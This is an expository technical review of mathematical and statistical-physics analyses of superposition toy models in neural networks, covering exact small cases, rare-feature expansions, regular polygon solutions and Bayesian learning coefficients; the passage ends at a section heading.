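# Analytic and statistical-physics theories of superposition toy models

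## What is the model, and what does it mean to solve it?

A neural network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, at each layer. Much research on the inner workings of networks starts from the hypothesis that this vector is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's space and adds to the vector in proportion to how strongly the property is present. A space of m dimensions can fit only m directions at right angles to one another, but a layer can hold more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A readout of one feature then also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. This interference is low when few features are active at once.

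Interest in superposition grew out of the observation that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is a separate phenomenon, in which the directions that represent different features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored at right angles and then rotated by 45 degrees relative to the neuron axes. Each neuron now responds to both features, but their directions still don't overlap and no information is lost.

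Nobody knows the features of a trained language model beforehand, so theories of superposition mostly concern artificial models whose features are known by construction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from a group led by the AI company Anthropic, introduced the standard one.

### The toy model

The input is a vector x of n numbers, and each coordinate x_i is one feature. The features are independent. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that on average K = np features are active. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the input to h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix expands it again, and a bias b and a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers by zero) complete the output:

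x̂ = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the mean squared error, in which each feature carries a weight I_i, its importance:

L = average over inputs of the sum over i of I_i (x_i − x̂_i)^2

Elhage and colleagues chose this design to mimic three things they believe about real features: most are rarely active (few words of text refer to Martin Luther King), there are far more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. They call the uniform distribution arbitrary.

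Column i of W is the feature vector w_i. Before the bias and the ReLU, output i equals

|w_i|^2 x_i + the sum over j ≠ i of (w_i·w_j) x_j

The first term is the signal. The second is crosstalk, and its size depends on the overlaps w_i·w_j and on which other features are active.

Later papers vary the setup. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, draw active values between 0 and 2. This multiplies every squared error by four but does not change the best W, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, train separate matrices for compressing and expanding. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, allow only the values 0 and 1. Notation also varies, and d is the number of features in one paper and the number of dimensions in another.

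| Source | Features, n | Width, m | Probability active, p | Expected number active, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | 1 − S | n(1 − S) |
| Guo and colleagues | n | m | p | Ē |
| Cowsik and colleagues | n_s | n_d | p | p n_s |
| Shi and colleagues | d | m | p | pd |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | p | pn |

### The linear baseline

Without the ReLU, the model is a linear autoencoder, and its best solution is a classical result. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, trace it to the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 on approximating matrices, and to work on autoencoders by Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989). The bias absorbs the means, so only the variation of the data around its mean matters. The optimal linear map then projects the data onto the m directions along which it varies most, which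 is principal component analysis (PCA). Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) note in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* that using one matrix for both steps does not worsen the best solution, because the optimal map is already symmetric.

For independent features, the principal directions can be the feature axes. The linear model keeps the m features with the largest product of importance and variance and drops the rest. W^T W is then the identity on the kept features and zero elsewhere, and the bias for each dropped feature equals that feature's mean. Dropping a feature adds its importance times its variance to the loss, and the variance is p/3 − p^2/4 for the data above. If all features are alike and have importance 1, the total loss is (n − m)(p/3 − p^2/4), which is linear in the width m. Making the features rarer does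 not change the fraction of variance lost.

Why can overlapping directions not improve on this? Take identical features and measure the loss in units of one feature's variance. It is then the sum of the squared entries of W^T W − I, where I is the identity matrix. Elhage and colleagues split essentially this sum into two competing parts:

sum over i of (1 − |w_i|^2)^2 + sum over i ≠ j of (w_i·w_j)^2

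The first part falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises as they interfere. W^T W has at least n − m zero eigenvalues, and each adds exactly 1 to the loss, whatever the feature directions are. So the loss is at least n − m, which dropping n − m features already achieves. Spreading all n features evenly, with |w_i|^2 = m/n, gives the same loss, but the model then recovers every feature at only a fraction m/n of its strength. Shi and colleagues show that storing all n at full length gives a loss of at least n(n − m)/m, which is n/m times the optimum.

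Training may not reach the minimum of the loss, even when that minimum is known. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) analyzes continuous-time gradient descent on linear autoencoders that use one matrix for both encoding and decoding. When the bottleneck is narrow, the initial weights are large and the data leave some directions empty, training can get stuck in those directions and never reach the PCA solution. Since this can happen in a linear model, it would be unwise to assume that training always reaches the minimum in networks with a ReLU.

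### What the ReLU changes

Let two features share one dimension in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with no bias. When only one of them is active,

(x_1, 0) → h = x_1 → W^T h = (x_1, −x_1) → ReLU → (x_1, 0)

(0, x_2) → h = −x_2 → W^T h = (−x_2, x_2) → ReLU → (0, x_2)

When only one feature is active, its crosstalk on the inactive feature is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens with probability p^2. Shi and colleagues compare this with the best linear readout of the same h, for features that are either 0 or 1. The linear readout explains half of each feature's variance however small p is. With the ReLU, the explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rare. Their second example puts three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees, where every overlap is −1/2. The model recovers any single active feature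 exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

The linear solution is therefore not the best one when features are rare. Guo and colleagues start from a bottleneck that stores m features at right angles and add one more, pointing opposite to one of those already there. This removes the added feature's variance from the loss, a reduction proportional to p. New errors occur only when two features are active together, so they increase the loss by an amount of order p^2, which is smaller than the reduction when p is small.

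The ReLU does not remove positive crosstalk, nor does it protect active features from negative crosstalk, which reduces their values. A slightly negative bias pushes small positive crosstalk below zero, where the ReLU removes it, but also lowers every active value. Longer feature vectors can partly compensate for this. A theory of the model has to determine how best to balance vector lengths, overlaps and biases.

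### Terms from statistical physics

Statistical physics derives the bulk behaviour of matter from rules for its many small parts, and much of the field's vocabulary still applies when the parts are features instead of atoms.

In the large-system limit, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit, n and m grow together until averages become exact. For example, in the networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained with n = 8192, the crosstalk has nearly the same variance at every output, so a single number describes it. Cowsik and colleagues take this limit with p and the ratio m/n fixed, whereas Guo and colleagues take K and m to be large but much smaller than n. A formula derived in one setting may not hold in the other.

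A mean-field approximation replaces the detailed influence of many other parts with their typical effect. Guo and colleagues make this approximation by treating the crosstalk on a feature as a random draw from a bell curve, with the same variance for every feature, and ignoring which features produced it.

An order parameter is a summary number whose behaviour differs between phases. In the same paper it is r/n, the fraction of features represented, where r = (Σ|w_i|²)² / Σ|w_i|⁴ and the sums run over all features. If k feature vectors have the same nonzero length and the rest are zero, r equals k.

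A phase transition is a point where the best solution changes qualitatively. It is continuous if the order parameter has a kink there but no jump. For example, r/n climbs to 1 as the width grows and then stays at 1. The transition is discontinuous if the solution jumps. As p falls in the case of two equally important features and one dimension, the best W switches abruptly from dropping one feature to storing both in opposite directions. Both arrangements have equal loss at the switch, so the lowest achievable loss changes slope there but does not jump. Physicists call the discontinuous kind first-order and the familiar continuous kind second-order.

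The switch in the two-feature model is perfectly sharp, even though the model is finite. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) argue in *Statistical physics of inference* that true phase transitions do not exist at finite size, and that a rapid but smooth change should be called a cross-over. Elhage and colleagues accordingly say that they use "phase change" in the looser sense of a discontinuous change. But the finite-size argument applies to systems at a positive temperature, where every configuration contributes to a smooth sum. Finding the best W corresponds to zero temperature, where the minimum is the lower of two smooth curves and can have a corner at any system size. The continuous transition of Guo and colleagues does need the large-system limit, because the width is a whole number and can be treated as varying smoothly only in a large system.

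### What counts as a solution

The loss depends on nm + n parameters, and nobody has a formula for its minimum at arbitrary n, m and p. "Solving the model" means different things in different papers. Exact minima and bounds are proved. An expansion for small p is rigorous if its author bounds the omitted terms. A solution found by assuming its form does not prove that the form is right, and a replica calculation is not a proof either.

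For the linear baseline, the minimum is exact. With the ReLU, exact work covers only very small cases, and even there the minimum may be over a few chosen weight settings rather than all possible ones. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues exactly compare the losses of three natural weight settings and find where one has a lower loss than another. They use trained networks as evidence for the separate claim that no other setting does better.

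An expansion for rare features groups inputs by how many features are active, and the loss is exactly the sum of the groups' contributions. Inputs with at most one active feature dominate when K = np is small; a small p alone is not enough. Guo and colleagues run experiments with n = 10,000 and K = 50, so p is only 0.005, but the chance that an input has exactly one active feature is about 10^−20. An expansion that keeps only inputs with at most one active feature would therefore describe almost none of the data.

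For large systems, the usual approach is to use an ansatz, an assumed form of the solution with a few free numbers. Cowsik and colleagues assume that the combined matrix (W^T W in the notation above) has the same value a all along its diagonal, that every bias equals b, and that the off-diagonal entries matter only through their typical size σ, so three numbers describe the whole network. Within the ansatz, they prove a lower bound on σ and construct weights that attain it. The ansatz rests on the observation that large trained networks have this symmetry and that their loss matches that of the constructed weights. This is good evidence about what training finds, but it does not exclude a less symmetric arrangement with a lower loss.

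Some results bound the minimal loss instead of computing it exactly. Any explicit choice of W and b gives an upper bound, while a lower bound must hold for every choice, as n − m does in the linear model. Some theorems concern a goal other than a small squared error. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove conditions under which the output is nonzero for exactly the active features, which a network could achieve while still getting their strengths wrong. They treat random inputs and worst-case inputs separately. A guarantee for nearly all inputs holds with many more active features than a guarantee for every input, so two correct capacity results can seem to contradict each other.

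The replica method averages over random data by considering several copies of the system. In *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, Reeves and Pfister (2019) call it "powerful but heuristic" and say that physicists often use it to conjecture formulas that mathematicians later prove by different methods. For example, in 2006 Michel Talagrand proved the formulas that Giorgio Parisi had proposed in 1980 for a model of disordered magnets. Reeves and Pfister proved the replica formulas for estimating an unknown signal from noisy random linear measurements. Given this record, an unproved replica formula deserves more trust than an ordinary conjecture, but it is still a conjecture.

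Replica results often appear together with message passing, an iterative estimation algorithm whose performance on large random problems can be predicted exactly. Conde Mendes and colleagues use both to study data with two hidden directions, one of which PCA cannot detect. They prove that a linear autoencoder performs PCA. They then use replicas to derive the best achievable estimate of the two directions, and find in an example that message passing closely matches this estimate. Their order parameters are the overlaps between the estimated directions and the true ones.

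## What do the smallest models show when solved exactly?

The smallest model with a bottleneck has n = 2 features and m = 1 dimension. Each feature vector is a single number, so W = (w_1, w_2), and simple integrals over the unit square give the loss. With the features distributed as before, each has mean p/2 and mean square p/3.

### Two features in one dimension

One option is to give feature 1 the whole dimension and drop feature 2, with W = (1, 0). The model reproduces feature 1 perfectly. If output 2 is always zero, the loss is the mean square of feature 2, which is p/3. With a bias, output 2 can equal the feature's mean instead, which lowers the loss to the variance, as in the linear model:

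L(dedicated) = p/3 − p²/4

Guo and colleagues charge the same price, adjusted for their range of values, for every dropped feature in models with thousands of features.

The other option is the opposed pair, W = (1, −1) with no bias. It errs only when both features are active, because the bottleneck then holds just the difference x_1 − x_2. The output for the larger feature is then too low by the value of the smaller one. The output for the smaller feature is zero, so it is also wrong by the value of the smaller one. The squared errors add up to twice the square of the smaller value. For two independent uniform numbers, the smaller has mean square 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

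L(opposed) = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

If the dedicated solution outputs the best constant for the dropped feature, the opposed pair has lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 0.2, the loss is 0.013 for the opposed pair and 0.057 for the dedicated solution. If the dropped feature's output had to be zero, the opposed pair would have lower loss for every p below 1. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, an online notebook that trains this model with biases, reports weights of opposite sign at p = 0.2. When both features are always active, training produces something like the linear solution.

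As p rises past 4/7, the slope of the lower of the two losses drops abruptly from 8/21 (about 0.38) to 1/21 (about 0.05), which makes the change first-order.

### Unequal importance

Now let feature 2 have importance I, with feature 1 fixed at importance 1. Dropping feature 2 costs I(p/3 − p²/4). In the opposed pair each feature contributes p²/6 to the squared error, so the pair costs (1 + I)p²/6. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 12/p gives

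I(4 − 3p) = 2p(1 + I), or I = 2p/(4 − 5p)

Above this boundary the opposed pair is better. At p = 0.1 the boundary is at I ≈ 0.057, so a feature that is active a tenth of the time is worth storing even if it is only about a seventeenth as important as its partner. For very rare features the boundary is close to p/2. If feature 2 is more important, exchanging the roles in the same argument shows that the model should drop feature 1 once I exceeds (4 − 5p)/(2p), which is 17.5 at p = 0.1. The two boundaries meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7, a triple point where all three arrangements have the same loss.

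These formulas compare fixed configurations without optimising the lengths of the feature vectors, so other weights could still give a better solution.

To compare the three configurations with trained networks, Elhage and colleagues varied I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The calculated and trained phase diagrams both have regions where the model ignores the extra feature, stores it in superposition or gives it the whole dimension, and the boundaries between these regions look sharp. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagram and reported in a comment on the paper that other activation functions give quite different-looking diagrams.

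### Three features in two dimensions

With n = 3 and m = 2, a model can give one feature its own dimension and let the other two share, or drop one feature and keep two at right angles. Elhage and colleagues compare four such arrangements. They leave out a fifth, in which all three features overlap. Let features 1 and 2 have importance 1 and feature 3 importance I. A feature with its own dimension neither causes nor suffers crosstalk, so the first four losses follow from the two-feature case:

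| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop feature 3 | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop feature 1 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Oppose features 2 and 3 | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Oppose features 1 and 2 | p²/3 |
| Three unit vectors at 120 degrees | (2 + I)(p²/8 + p³/24) |

For I below 1, the model either drops feature 3 or pairs it with another feature, and the boundary is again I = 2p/(4 − 5p). For I above 1, feature 3 gets its own dimension whatever p is. The other two features share the remaining dimension if p is below 4/7; otherwise the model drops one of them. Once feature 3 has its own dimension, increasing its importance therefore changes nothing, whereas in the two-feature model a sufficiently important feature always causes the other to be dropped.

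The last row of the table shows the omitted arrangement, the triangle. Like the opposed pairs, it is exact whenever only one feature is active. When two are active, each active feature's output is wrong by half the other feature's value or by its own value, whichever is smaller, and the mean squared error is 1/16. When all three are active, it is 1/6. Adding these up gives the formula in the table. For every p and I, this loss exceeds that of the better opposed pair, so omitting the triangle does not affect the comparison.

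This is a little surprising, because elsewhere in the same paper Elhage and colleagues call the equilateral triangle optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features. With values uniform on [0, 1], the triangle has a loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8, while an opposed pair plus a dedicated feature has a loss of p²/3. Adjusting lengths and biases changes either loss only by terms of order p³ or smaller, so the triangle's loss stays slightly higher when features are rare. This is true even though the triangle spreads the crosstalk over three pairs of features instead of concentrating it in one.

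### The exact loss without biases

The comments and replications at the end of Elhage and colleagues' paper include one by Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, who found the exact expected loss for n = 2 and m = 1 as a function of both weights, with the biases left out. With this formula, one can search the whole loss surface for minima instead of checking only a few chosen configurations.

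The distribution of each feature is a spike of weight 1 − p at zero plus a uniform part of weight p, so the expectation splits into separate integrals for neither, one or both features being active. Integrating only over the inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive removes the ReLU, leaving polynomials integrated over pieces of the unit square.

McGrath found minima that resemble the dedicated solution and the opposed pair, though often with somewhat different weights. McGrath also found a new phase, which he or she calls the "confused feature" regime, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign. It appears when both features are important and often active. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised such a solution could exist without correlated features.

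The case of equal importance can be solved by hand. If the weights have the same sign, no output is negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the model is linear. The best weights then point along the direction in which the inputs have the largest mean square. Because features are never negative, that direction is the diagonal, so W = (1/√2, 1/√2) for every p. Both outputs equal the average of x_1 and x_2, and the loss is the mean of (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which is p/3 − p²/4.

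That is exactly the loss of the dedicated solution with its best constant. Without biases, the dedicated solution has a loss of p/3, and the similar weights do better because they capture the features' average value, which a bias would otherwise supply. The new phase is therefore due in large part to the lack of biases. If both solutions can use a constant, their losses are equal when the features are equally important, and the dedicated solution has a lower loss than weights of exactly 1/√2 when one feature is more important.

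For weights of opposite sign, equal lengths turn out best. With W = (a, −a) the loss is

L(a) = (2/3)p(1 − p)(1 − a²)² + p²(2/3 − a²/2 + a⁴/6)

The first term comes from inputs with one active feature and favours a = 1. The second comes from inputs with two active features and favours longer vectors, which partly make up for what the features subtract from each other. The minimum is at a² = (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). At p = 0.1 the best length is 1.007, and using it instead of 1 lowers the loss by only about a third of a percent, so the fixed-length comparison was accurate for rare features.

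With its best length, the opposed pair has lower loss than the similar weights for p below about 0.582, which is close to 4/7 ≈ 0.571. At p ≈ 0.582, the best weights jump from about (1.06, −1.06) to (0.71, 0.71). This agrees with McGrath's report that the transition between the two phases appears discontinuous. McGrath also found a minimum that moves smoothly through weight space as p varies, which explains why the trained phase diagram is blurry around the triple point.

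### Why training can miss the best solution

Two minima can coexist, and McGrath notes that near a transition the global minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction than a local one. A minimum's basin is the set of starting weights from which training ends there.

In the equal-importance model without biases, gradient descent can end at a much worse solution than the best one, even far from the transition. Suppose both weights start positive and at most 1. If w_2 gets close to zero, gradient descent increases it again, because a small positive w_2 makes output 2 a rough estimate of feature 2 whenever feature 1 is active. Gradient descent with small steps therefore never reaches the region of opposite signs, and it ends at (1/√2, 1/√2) however rare the features are. Random initial weights have the same sign half the time. At p = 0.1, these same-sign runs end with a loss of 0.031, about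 nine times that of the opposed pair.

Biases change the loss surface, so this count doesn't carry over directly to the full model, but it is still a good reason to train several networks at each setting before drawing a phase diagram from the results. McGrath suggests that larger models also have several minima, and that jumps between them could explain the sudden drops in loss that Elhage and colleagues saw during training.

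### Why the method stops at tiny sizes

The number of integrals grows very quickly with n. Any subset of the n features may be active, which gives 2^n cases. Within each case, each output's ReLU switches on at a boundary, and these boundaries divide the inputs into regions, each with a different polynomial. For two opposed features, a single diagonal line divides a square. For n = 20 and m = 5, a size Elhage and colleagues use in their first experiments, there are about a million subsets, and 20 boundaries can divide the five-dimensional bottleneck into as many as 21,700 regions. The boundaries also move with the weights, so a formula that holds for one W may fail for another nearby, and finding the minimum means searching through many formulas.

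One way around this difficulty is to keep only inputs with one active feature. The Alignment Forum post *some notes on the mathematics of toy autoencoding problems* also raises this idea. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derive a closed formula for the loss on such inputs, including biases, and use it to study feature vectors arranged as regular polygons. The formula still has separate cases for each pair of features, depending on the sign of their overlap and whether the bias is large enough to cancel it.

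Another approach is to replace the ReLU with a smoother function. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) uses an odd power, t^k, with no biases and with feature values symmetric around zero. The output is then a single polynomial everywhere. The paper measures how far the best W lowers the loss below that of a model that always outputs zero. Storing features at right angles gives a reduction proportional to pm. With superposition and k of at least 3, the reduction is proportional to pm^k when p is below about m^(−k) and n exceeds m^k, as if the bottleneck had m^k dimensions instead of m.

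However, these results are upper and lower bounds with unspecified constants rather than exact minima, and the bounds no longer match for larger p. The lower bound also relies on an intricate set of feature vectors built from finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would find a similar set.

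## What does the loss become when features are very rare?

When features are rare, nearly all of the 2^n possible sets of active features hardly ever occur, and an approximation can ignore them.

### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

A given set of s features is active, and everything else inactive, with probability p^s(1 − p)^(n−s). Let L_s be the average squared error for one such set, summed over all sets of size s. The loss is then exactly

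L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n

Elhage and colleagues use this expansion to explain why superposition occurs. L_0 is the error on an empty input, where output i should be zero but equals ReLU(b_i). L_0 is therefore the sum of ReLU(b_i)², which penalises positive biases and ignores negative ones. Because the weight on L_0 is close to 1, a useful positive bias can be no larger than about p, and it lowers the loss only at order p². To first order in p, the loss is therefore pL_1, with every bias zero or negative.

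Now let feature i alone be active, with value x. Output i is ReLU(|w_i|²x + b_i), and every other output j is ReLU((w_i·w_j)x + b_j). If the biases are zero, all errors are proportional to x, and x² averages 1/3. With equal importances,

L_1 = (1/3) × [sum over i of (1 − |w_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of max(0, w_i·w_j)²]

The bracket is the linear model's loss without the negative overlaps. Each positive overlap raises it, so feature vectors effectively repel each other until they are at least 90 degrees apart. Dropping a feature adds 1 to the bracket and so p/3 to the loss. The linear model's loss can't fall below n − m, but with the ReLU the bracket can reach zero even when n exceeds m.

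### Two features per dimension

The bracket is zero if every vector has length 1 and no two vectors have a positive dot product. How many vectors can meet the second condition in m dimensions?

If u is one of the vectors, each of the others splits into a part along u and a remainder perpendicular to it. The parts along u are zero or point opposite to u, so they contribute zero or more to the overlap between any two of the other vectors. The remainders must then have overlaps of zero or less, which is the original condition in m − 1 dimensions. At most one remainder is zero, because two vectors pointing exactly opposite to u would have a positive overlap. Each extra dimension therefore allows at most two more vectors, u and one pointing opposite to it. One dimension allows two, so m dimensions allow at most 2m.

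A model without biases can therefore store every feature with no loss of order p as long as n ≤ 2m. When n = 2m, the only arrangement that achieves this is m opposed pairs of features, with the pairs at right angles to one another. Each pair adds p²/3 to the loss, as in the two-feature model. For 20 features in 10 dimensions at p = 0.01, the total loss is 0.00033, about a hundredth of the linear model's 0.033.

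For n between m and 2m, many arrangements have no cost of order p, and the order-p² term decides between them. Take two unit vectors with overlap −g. When both features are active, output 1 is too low by g x_2 or by x_1, whichever is smaller. Averaging the squares and adding the error of output 2 gives a cost of p²(2g² − g³)/3 for the pair. If m + 1 vectors spread out evenly, as a triangle does in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, every g is 1/m and the costs add up to

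p² × [1/3 + (m − 1)/(6m²)]

One opposed pair plus m − 1 dedicated features has a loss of p²/3, which is slightly lower than the loss of a regular simplex of m + 1 features for every m above 1. The triangle's slightly higher loss in the three-feature model is the m = 2 case.

The expansion as a whole needs K = np to be small, but this result can hold for larger K if the vectors fall into groups at right angles to one another. Features in different groups never interfere, so the loss is a sum over groups, and each group has its own expansion, which is accurate when few of its members are active together. For opposed pairs, the loss is exactly mp²/3, however large K is. Elhage and colleagues make a related observation about trained networks, where each feature often interferes with only a few others.

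Whether the features are independent matters more. If the two members of a pair always occur together, they are both active with probability p instead of p², and the pair adds p/3 to the loss, which is no better than dropping one of them. If they never occur together, the pair adds nothing. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on both kinds of data, features that occur together ended up at right angles and mutually exclusive features ended up in opposite directions.

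### The comparison with charges on a sphere

The Thomson problem is to arrange equal electric charges on a sphere so that their energy, the sum of 1/distance over all pairs, is as small as possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that L_1 leads to a similar problem if the biases are zero, the features are equally important, and a fixed number of vectors have length 1 while the rest are zero. When all the vectors have length 1, the problem is to arrange them to minimise the sum of ReLU(w_i·w_j)² (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). The analogy has some empirical support, because Elhage and colleagues found groups of features in trained networks shaped like tetrahedra and square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees), which solve the Thomson problem for four and eight charges.

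Charges repel each other at every distance, but features repel only when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Five charges on a sphere settle with two at the poles and three around the equator. With five features in three dimensions, this arrangement adds nothing to the loss at order p, but the same is true of many others. At order p² it adds 0.708p², more than the 0.667p² for two opposed pairs and one feature with its own dimension.

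Fixing the number and length of the vectors also removes the most important decision in superposition, how many features to store. Six charges on a circle form a hexagon, but for six features in two dimensions without biases, the bracket is lower for a pentagon with one feature dropped. The pentagon gives 1.80, while a hexagon gives 3 at length 1 and 2 at its best squared length of 2/3. Dropping two features and storing the other four as opposed pairs also gives 2.

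### What a negative bias buys

With more than 2m features, some overlaps must be positive, and a negative bias can reduce the resulting crosstalk. If a feature has length 1 and bias −β, its own output falls by β, or to zero if it was smaller than β. This adds 3β² − 2β³ to the bracket. Crosstalk from a positive overlap g falls from g² to (g − β)³/g, a reduction of about 3gβ when β is small. Since this reduction is proportional to β while the added error is proportional to β², a small enough negative bias always lowers the loss for a feature that receives positive crosstalk.

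Longer vectors can make up for part of the lost signal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies every output by α. If features take only the values 0 and 1, this rescaling can make the output exactly match any input with one active feature. Suppose the feature vectors have unit length and g is the largest overlap between any two of them. Setting every bias to −g and then rescaling with α = 1/(1 − g) makes the active output exactly 1 and all others 0. This works for any number of distinct directions, even in a plane, so L_1 alone does not limit how many such features fit.

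Inputs with two active features limit the range of p over which L_1 describes the loss. For 100 evenly spaced directions in a plane, α is about 507, and when two neighbouring features are active, both outputs are about 507 instead of 1. These errors make L_2 so large that L_1 describes the loss only at extremely small p.

When feature values are spread between 0 and 1, rescaling cannot correct for the bias even if only one feature is active, because the bias subtracts the same amount from strong and weak activations and no single factor α can restore both. Each extra feature now increases the loss at order p.

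### Regular polygons in the plane

Chen and colleagues worked out this cost exactly for inputs with one active feature, chosen at random from the n, with a value uniform between 0 and 1. Their loss is H/(3n), where the potential H extends the bracket above to models with biases. For biases of zero or less, each feature i contributes an error on its own output,

(1 − |w_i|²)² − 3(1 − |w_i|²)b_i + 3b_i² + b_i³/|w_i|⁴ + b_i³/|w_i|²

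and, for every other feature j whose overlap with i exceeds −b_i, the crosstalk

(w_i·w_j + b_i)³/(w_i·w_j)

Smaller overlaps add nothing. If |w_i|² ≤ −b_i, the output never switches on, and the own-output error is 1, the same as for a dropped feature. In the full toy model with independent features, the loss is pH/3 to first order.

For m = 2, Chen and colleagues looked for critical points, where the slope of H is zero in every direction. They found regular polygons with four to eight corners, with any remaining features dropped. Solving for the best length and bias gives these values:

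| Polygon | Length of each vector | Bias | H | Increase from the polygon above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 | 0.881 |
| Octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 | 1.024 |

A dropped feature adds 1 to H, so representing a feature lowers the loss only if it adds less than 1. The last column shows that the fifth, sixth and seventh features each add less than 1. The eighth adds slightly more than 1, so with n = 8 a heptagon with one feature dropped has a lower loss than the octagon. Among these polygons, the one with the lowest loss therefore represents up to seven features in two dimensions, compared with four that can be represented without adding to H. Chen and colleagues call their classification partial, so a less regular arrangement could still have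 a lower loss.

With n = 6, the loss is 0.06874 for a pentagon with the sixth feature dropped and 0.04819 for a hexagon. Without the biases, the pentagon had the lower loss. A third critical point is a pentagon whose dropped feature has a bias of 1/12, with a loss of 0.06180. The positive bias helps here because there are no empty inputs. Each feature is active a sixth of the time and has a mean of 1/12, so a bias equal to that mean lowers the loss by the mean squared, 0.0069. In the full toy model, the same correction lowers the loss by only p²/4.

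The hexagon is simple enough to check by hand. Its vectors have |w|² = 1.744 and b = −0.618. Each feature overlaps positively only with its two neighbours, by half of |w|², or 0.872. Its own-output error is

0.553 − 1.379 + 1.146 − 0.078 − 0.135 = 0.107

Each neighbour adds (0.872 − 0.618)³/0.872 = 0.019 of crosstalk. The sum is about 0.145 per feature, and the loss is a third of that, 0.048.

Nearly three quarters of the loss is thus error in the active feature's own output, which results from keeping crosstalk low. This output is zero until the feature's value passes 0.35. It is then too low until the value reaches 0.83 and too high above that, reaching 1.13 when it should be 1. The neighbours' outputs stay at zero until the active feature's value passes 0.71.

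An experiment by Elhage and colleagues indicates how rare features must be for L_1 to suffice. They stored five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05 and found a pentagon. When they made one feature rarer than the others, the pentagon stretched, and once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposed pairs. If the rare feature is active r times as often as the others, dropping it gives an L_1 loss of r in units of H, while keeping the regular pentagon gives 0.190 + 0.047r, which is lower as long as r exceeds 0.2. By L_1 alone, the pentagon should therefore have survived until the feature was at least five times rarer. Inputs with two active features evidently still matter at p = 0.05, even with only five features.

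### Which polygon does learning find?

With limited data, the polygon with the lowest loss need not be the most probable one. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, so a region of settings can have a high total probability because it fits well or because it is large. The local learning coefficient λ measures the size of the region around a solution. As Levine explains, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a small λ means that many settings do almost equally well. For a well-behaved minimum, λ is half the number of parameters that the solution pins down. The hexagon has λ = 8.5, because it fixes all 18 weights and biases except for an overall rotation. The pentagon has λ = 7, because the dropped feature's bias and two weights can also vary without changing the loss. With N training samples, the most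 probable region is approximately the one that minimizes N × loss + λ log N + a constant. The pentagon should therefore be more probable when N is small, because its λ is smaller, and the hexagon should be more probable when N is large, because its loss is lower. Chen and colleagues predicted the switch at N = 601.

They then drew samples from the Bayesian distribution and saw the switch at N between 600 and 700. The match with their prediction is weaker than it looks, because their probability model halves the squared error but their prediction uses the full loss. Including the half moves the predicted switch to about 1,300. The experiment still supports the predicted direction, from pentagons at small N to hexagons at large N.

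Gradient descent behaved differently from sampling. Chen and colleagues started networks near a square and trained them on 1,000 examples, a dataset size at which sampling mostly gave hexagons. Some runs moved to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. None went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Levine calls it an open question whether the Bayesian theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

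The shape of the loss explains why the hexagon is hard to reach. If the dropped feature has a negative bias, its output stays at zero when its vector changes a little, so the loss is flat and provides no gradient. If it has the positive bias of 1/12, adding a short sixth vector creates more crosstalk than it recovers signal, so the loss rises. Chen and colleagues confirm that the pentagon with the positive bias is a local minimum, apart from rotations. Its loss is 28 percent above the hexagon's, and training would need a large or lucky step to leave it. This may also be why models don't arrange six independent features as a hexagon, as Elhage and colleagues observed, although the features in their models may not have been rare enough.

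## How should limited capacity be divided among features?

Exact solutions and expansions compare particular arrangements of feature vectors, such as opposed pairs and polygons. In 2022, Scherlis and colleagues instead first worked out the best way to divide the m available dimensions among the features, then asked which vectors achieve that division. Shi and colleagues review this approach in their survey.

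### Feature capacity

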